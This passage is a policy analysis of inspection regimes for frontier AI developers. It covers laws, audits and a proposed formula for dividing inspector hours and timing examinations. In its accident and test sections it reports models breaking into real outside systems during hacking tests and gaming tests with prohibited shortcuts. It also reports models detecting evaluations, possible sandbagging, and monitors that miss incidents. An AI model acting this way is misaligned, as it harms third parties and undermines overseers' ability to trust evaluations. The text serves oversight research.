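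Later frameworks put more weight on capability. OpenAI's 2025 version applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability that its existing safeguards don't cover. This criterion is closer to what matters, but it requires tests that can still distinguish between models' abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, reports that Anthropic's best tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to detect improvement. The post also reports an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters meant to block misuse, that Anthropic had not noticed at the time.

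Anthropic's current policy also schedules risk reports by the calendar, with one due every three to six months. The August report covered February to July. The company then finished training at least two more internal models, one in August or September and another in September or October. METR's review of the August report appeared almost four months after the date of the models it assessed. At twice the old pace of progress, AI advances as much in that time as it once did in more than seven months.

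A trigger can also be based on expected progress. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research by AI, which the company can meet through either observed or expected acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Such a trigger can bring in stronger precautions before a dangerous model exists, which no test of a finished model can do. But it relies on the company's own forecast, and Anthropic's redactions included METR's account of the forecasts METR saw.

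Companies can also change their triggers. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards, including detailed warning signs, by the time it had a model that needed the third. When it released such a model in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy outdated. Under SB 53, a large developer can still switch to a weaker framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days, and it can face a penalty for breaking the framework it has published.

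### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Frequency | Depth | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | No minimum; the AI Office decides case by case | From a document request to a full evaluation of a model | Documents, the model and its source code | Can require changes or withdrawal; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | By each release, then generally every six months for the most capable models | Company's own report, usually with outside evaluation | The AI Office receives the report | None of its own; the AI Office can use the Act |
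| California SB 53 (law) | Yearly framework review; reports at release; summaries of internal risks normally every three months | Company's own assessments | No right to test models or visit | Penalties up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours; no inspection schedule | Company's framework and reports | No routine inspections | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
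| UK and US government testers (voluntary) | Mostly around major releases | Expert tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | Whatever each company agrees to | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditor due by 31 December 2026; no interval for audits | Whether controls work as intended; no set method | Undefined | None for the auditor; the board committee is to see that problems are fixed |
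| METR's staff inside Anthropic (voluntary) | Continuous since October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Can publish findings, subject to narrow redactions; can't order changes |
| Companies' own frameworks (voluntary, but SB 53 penalises breaches) | Set by time, effective compute, capability or expected progress | Chosen by the company | Full, for the company's own staff | The company can delay a release, or rewrite the framework |

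## Setting inspection intensity for frontier AI developers

No law yet specifies how often officials should inspect a frontier AI developer, so a regulator with inspection powers would have to set its own schedule. It could follow most of the steps that aviation, banking and nuclear regulators use, but some of those steps need data that nobody has for AI.

### What is easier and harder than in other industries

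Only five to ten US companies are at the frontier, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A regulator with so few firms can give each one a dedicated team and use its risk ranking to choose which models, projects and computer systems to inspect within each company.

Fees could easily pay for this. At the NRC's rate of $337 an hour, 60,000 hours of inspection would cost $20.2 million a year, or about $4 million for each of five developers. That is 0.8% of the revenue of the smallest company that faces California's heaviest duties. AI specialists would cost more than nuclear inspectors, but even tripling the hourly rate would raise the fee to just 2.4% of that company's revenue.

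AI developers also keep far more detailed records than most industries. A transcript shows what a model wrote and did, and often its written reasoning, while airline inspectors have no comparable record of mechanics' work. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts when it looked for cases of its models reaching the internet without permission.

The main difficulty is that nobody has agreed how to measure whether a model is safe. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, but AI models are assessed with many separate tests, whose results can conflict. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests models. In 62.8% of cases, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to get a high score without doing the task, the worst rate published. But two other Google models, Gemini 4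 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Averaging these results into one score for Google would not accurately describe any of the three models.

A regulator also can't use a lottery like OSHA's to measure the benefit of an hour of inspection, because that method required thousands of workplaces. With five developers, the regulator can only randomise inspections within each company.

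Inspections of AI developers are also harder to time. Regulators certify an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, but AI developers use new models internally before releasing them, and some they never release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release generally. Inspectors who came only before each release would not have examined that model.

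### Finding equivalents for flights, mechanics and accidents

The measures that regulators use elsewhere have rough counterparts in AI.

| Measure elsewhere | Possible AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, such as flights | Computing power spent running models, inside the company and for customers | Counts a harmless chat the same as an agent with access to servers |
| Strain, such as flights per mechanic | Work done by AI per person who reviews it | Companies may define a review differently |
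| New technology | Gains in ability, and new tools or permissions | General tests may miss a specific danger |
| Accidents | Models harming outside people or systems | Rare, and often found only by searching |
| Precursors | Rule-breaking in tests | Behaviour in tests may differ from behaviour in use |

The measure of strain matters most where AI does much of a company's own research. Suppose AI agents write 10,000 changes to a company's code each week and 200 engineers review them, which is 50 changes per engineer. A year later the agents write 60,000 changes a week and there are 240 engineers, so each has 250 to review. A regulator that counted only staff would see 20% growth and miss the fivefold rise in each reviewer's workload. Either the engineers have better tools or they are approving changes they have barely read, and an inspector can find out which by watching them work.

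Regulators can ask almost the same five questions about changes in AI technology as about the 737 MAX's flight software. For example, giving an old model internet access lets it do more and act in new conditions, even though its test scores have not changed.

### The accidents of 2026

Frontier AI developers have an accident record of sorts, because in 2026 several companies' models entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic found four such incidents, involving seven test runs. In each, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

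If the four incidents were independent, the expected number over the same period could have been anywhere from about one to ten. But they were not really independent, because the same outside contractor had built all four tests. A regulator could reasonably count them as one accident in Anthropic's management of its contractors, in which case the expected number could have been anywhere from almost zero to about 5.6.

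The record is even less useful for comparing companies, because it depends on who has looked, and a developer that never searched would have no incidents on record. Axios reports that Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found the fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other incidents as serious.

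Early explanations can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to favour whichever interpretation let them continue. A regulator that based its inspection schedule on the July explanation would have spent most of its extra hours on network settings and few on the models.

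Even so, the cases are useful for deciding where to look, because one well-documented accident is enough for that. The contractor's role resembles SabreTech's in the ValuJet crash, which suggests that inspectors should examine the firms that build developers' test environments. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, so a regulator shouldn't rely on them alone.

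Inspection can also cause accidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 hacking tests on seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. It found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so better network settings alone would not have prevented this. AISI found no resulting harm. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it added before resuming most of its testing around 1 October. A regulator should plan for such pauses and for the cost of making its tests safe.

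### Counting rule-breaking instead

Precursors are far more common. In another set of hacking tests, AISI ran each of five models 475 times and counted the runs in which the model used a prohibited shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If the runs were independent, two models equally likely to break the rules would very rarely show a gap that wide. The gap between GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) could easily be due to chance. So a few hundred runs can separate the best of these models from the worst but can't reliably rank the ones in between. AISI treats all the rates as minimums because its monitoring software may have missed some cases.

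Nobody has yet shown that models which break more rules in tests cause more accidents. A regulator could start checking this by running the same tests on every developer's models each quarter and comparing the results with later incidents. It would need several years of data, and the models would change many times in that period.

Anthropic built a closer precursor by recreating the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. This test measures the dangerous behaviour more directly, but companies can train models to pass a test based on a known accident without fixing whatever would cause the next one.

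### Models that know they are being tested

Firms often behave better when they know an inspector is coming, as American polluters did on monitored days. AI models can also detect when they are being tested, so test results may be a poor guide to how they behave in use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

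The comparison with firms is limited because a model that notices a test doesn't always behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. The researchers compared a safety test with similar situations in records of real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

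The results seem to have depended on what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the tests only approximately matched real cases. But if a model's awareness of being tested can either raise or lower its score, a regulator can't correct for it by marking every score down.

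Anthropic's own reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. A regulator could require developers to report both.

A model might also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Anthropic raises this possibility in a risk report described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A low score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a clean engine inspection.

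Random timing worked on Chilean fish sellers because they needed to know the day of an inspection to prepare for it. It does little to stop a model from detecting a test, because the clues are in the test's contents, such as made-up data or an obstacle that looks planted. Unannounced visits are still worth making because they keep the company's staff from preparing a special version of the model or cleaning up a project beforehand.

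The closest equivalent to an unannounced inspection of the model itself is a review of records of its real work. Inspectors could randomly sample transcripts from internal use, compare them with test results for similar tasks, and track the gap. Replaying real conversations in a simulation is less reliable because models can spot inconsistencies in the simulated parts, as OpenAI found.

Reading a few hundred transcripts is unlikely to find rare accidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 runs and found three incidents, which involved only six of those runs. A random sample of 300 would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six, and inspectors would have needed to sample about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Searching on that scale requires software, which can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it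 relied on the model's written reasoning and misclassified the setting as simulated. Inspectors should therefore also search for the actions themselves, such as connections to outside addresses.

### Who should examine developers, and with what powers

Most detailed proposals would give outsiders more access than any law now requires. They differ on who the outsiders should be and which companies should have to give them access.

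Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law single out companies, for example by their annual spending on AI research, rather than models by the computing power used to train them. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a California bill from the same year. Training compute is also hard to define, because lawmakers would have to decide whether it includes failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

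It makes sense for inspection to cover companies rather than individual models, because security, internal use and contractors involve all of a company's models. A spending threshold would also become outdated as the cost of building a dangerous model falls, and it would miss a small laboratory that found a cheap method. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what duties covered companies should have, so their proposal is compatible with anything from publishing a safety plan to constant inspection.

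In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes bank-style supervision. By law, a company could train a frontier model only if it accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports, and could ask for more documents, interview staff and observe internal meetings. At first they might only share good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also see new model abilities and internal uses that a company had not made public.

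A more intensive version of this plan would also have a dedicated team supervise each developer continuously. The argument for continuous supervision is that the worst dangers may arise unpredictably while a company is using a model to build its successor. The team might need to be on site only when examining a model's internal workings, which it would do there so that no copy of the model had to leave the building.

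Private auditors could do much of this work instead. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far readers can trust an audit. An AAL-1 audit, which matches the best current practice, examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and assess the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors verify continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, according to the paper, so no auditor can currently promise that a developer has not misled it.

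Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management periodically, return after major releases or serious incidents, and use software to monitor whatever changes fastest. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which gives them relevant experience and an interest in more auditing.

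Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market of private ones yet. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Government teams would test the models, and a standing oversight team like the Federal Reserve's would examine each company's safety practices. Examiners would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough, a judgement ARI would never delegate.

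Under this plan, companies would file confidential reports every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, including what share of the AI's output people checked. They would report any major change within four business days. An incident or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination. Private verifiers would join later, only in subjects where the government had certified that enough of them were competent, and developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. The government would always do some examinations itself, partly to check the verifiers' work. That would help avoid the dependence that corrupted Gujarat's auditors.

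ARI expects the government to run short of examiners' time before it runs short of expertise. If Congress passed the duties without the dedicated funding and hiring powers ARI also wants, examiners would probably leave some work undone, as FAA inspectors did.

### Disclosure and liability

A government could replace most of this inspection by making companies publish more and pay for the harm they cause. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation, including these lighter methods, can achieve the goal, and the goal is worth the risk of giving officials so much discretion. Wills believes frontier AI meets both conditions.

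Disclosure has already worked once without an inspector. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic's findings gave other companies a specific fault to look for. Disclosure costs the state little and lets customers, researchers and rivals look for problems that a small regulator would miss.

Liability makes companies pay for harm and lets them choose the precautions, which is sensible when they know much more about their models than officials do. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Liability doesn't require officials to guess which inspections will matter, or to form long relationships with companies that could make them lenient. Many of the gravest risks are still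 speculative, so a heavy inspection regime built now might focus on the wrong ones.

Liability and disclosure both have gaps where the stakes are highest. A company worth $200 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent such an accident. Victims would also have to show which model caused the harm and that the company had been careless. Disclosure depends on the company to publish information against its interests. With private access, METR found that one of Anthropic's public reports understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

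Inspection therefore adds most where an accident could cost more than the company is worth, or where only the company can see the danger. Ordinary harms, such as faulty advice to customers, can mostly be left to the courts. The two approaches also work together. Under ARI's plan, passing an examination would not protect a company from lawsuits.

### Secrecy, capture and competence

The inspection fees are small next to these companies' budgets, but inspections also take up researchers' time answering questions and can delay a useful product. A delay is easiest to justify when it is short and has a stated reason.

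A more serious objection is that inspectors who can see a developer's methods and security weaknesses become a target for spies and criminals, a risk Wills acknowledges. Inspectors can reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material on the company's own computers and limiting access to a few people. But published findings will then leave out evidence that outsiders would need to check them. A second government team with the same access could review the work, which is better than no check but less convincing than a public one.

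Capture is a particular danger when companies can offer inspectors much higher salaries than the state. Rotating inspectors and comparing companies can help, but regulators can't rotate many people if only a few dozen have the skills. Supervisors with discretion might also treat similar companies differently, or their task might spread to every complaint about AI and distract them from catastrophic risks. A law could limit their scope by listing the risks they may examine.

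The evidence is mixed on whether a government can do this work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the US government lacks the technical expertise. AISI shows that a state body can recruit people able to test the most advanced models. But its hardest hacking test took five months to build, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI said the test was beaten the first time it was used. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. A regulator needs staff hours to build tests as well as to run them.

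### Dividing 60,000 hours among five developers

Suppose a regulator oversees five hypothetical developers and has 60,000 inspector hours a year, equivalent to just over 40 inspectors at the NRC's 1,481 hours per person.

The regulator holds back 20%, or 12,000 hours, for events such as serious accidents, tips from staff and unexpected leaps in ability. METR's study of research at Anthropic took about 800 hours, so the reserve would cover about 15 investigations of that size. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026, and investigating all three at 800 hours each would have used a fifth of the reserve.

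Another 10%, or 6,000 hours, goes to random checks, enough for 60 checks of 100 hours each. If software gives each developer a 23% chance of a check every week, each would average about 12 checks a year and have a 3% chance of going a quarter without one. Inspectors also choose the project and transcripts at random.

The regulator divides the other 42,000 hours by size, growth and change. It gives each developer a weight, adapted from the formula for fast-growing firms:

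weight = S^0.7 × √W × (1 + 0.1Q)

S is the computing power the developer expects to use for running models over the coming year, including internal use, relative to the smallest developer's. W is the factor by which AI work per human reviewer has grown since the last full examination, with a minimum of 1. Q is the number of "yes" answers to the five questions about technological change. Every developer gets at least 3,000 hours, enough for about two inspectors.

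| Developer | S | W | Q | Hours a year | Per examination, if quarterly | Per examination, if eight a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 9,730 | 2,430 | 1,220 |
| Birch | 8 | 2.0 | 4 | 14,980 | 3,750 | 1,870 |
| Cedar | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 6,840 | 1,710 | 860 |
| Damson | 2 | 3.0 | 5 | 7,450 | 1,860 | 930 |
| Elm | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 3,000 | 750 | 380 |

Birch is smaller than Alder but gets about 54% more hours, because its reviewers have twice as much to check and its technology has changed more. Damson is half the size of Cedar but gets slightly more time. Elm would have had only about 1,800 hours without the minimum.

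Every number in the formula is an assumption, including the 0.7 borrowed from banking, and so are the shares for events and random checks. Replacing 0.7 with 1, which makes hours proportional to size, would move only about 2,900 of the 42,000 hours (7%), mostly from Damson to Alder and Birch. But Damson would lose 28% of its time, so the choice matters a good deal to a small, fast-changing company.

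### How often to return

The time between examinations should depend on how quickly the last one goes out of date. One way to measure this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the regulator can tolerate a change of 3.5 points between examinations, the interval in years is 3.5 divided by the yearly rise, or about three months at the current pace. A change of 3.5 points is roughly the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which it released the following March.

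| Points gained a year | Longest interval | Examinations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (models without step-by-step reasoning) | 30 weeks | 1.7 |
| 14 (recent pace of the leading models) | 13 weeks | 4 |
| 28 (twice that pace) | 6.5 weeks | 8 |
| 42 (three times that pace) | 4.3 weeks | 12 |

The 14 points are estimated from data, but the 3.5 points are an assumption. No one has shown that a 3.5-point gain is safe to leave unexamined or that a 5-point gain is not. A regulator could adjust the figure by checking at each visit how many of its previous conclusions still hold. If a fifth had failed within three months, the regulator should return sooner.

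An average pace also does not show sudden jumps. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's best score rose from 145.8 to 153.1 when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a gain of about twice the tolerated change. The regulator should therefore inspect again when the interval ends or when the score of a developer's best internal model has risen by 3.5 points, whichever comes first. Developers would have to run the index's tests on unreleased models and report the scores, because Epoch AI's public list would show the gain only after release.

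The index is barely precise enough for this. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either side of the estimate. If the errors in two such scores were independent, a measured gain of 3.5 points could reflect a true change anywhere from a 1-point loss to an 8-point gain. The general score can also miss a rise in one dangerous skill, such as hacking. The regulator should use the score to bring an examination forward, never to postpone one, and should set separate triggers for the skills that worry it most.

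METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, so it would be reasonable to examine a company like it every six and a half weeks. But if the total hours stayed the same, each examination would be half as deep. To keep the same depth for all five developers, the regulator would need 84,000 hours for scheduled examinations instead of 42,000, or about 28 more inspectors.

The regulator can reduce the number of extra inspectors it needs by not repeating every part of the inspection. Suppose 40% of the scheduled hours go to matters that change slowly, such as how the board handles warnings, and inspectors cover those once a year. Then only the other 60%, or 25,200 hours, has to double, which requires 17 more inspectors.

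A regulator that can't hire enough inspectors in time could limit how a company uses a new model until inspectors have checked it. The company might use the model on isolated computers straight away, but wait for a short check before letting it work on its own monitoring systems or help train the next model. This would slow the company's research, so the regulator should have to finish the check within a fixed number of days or let the work go ahead.
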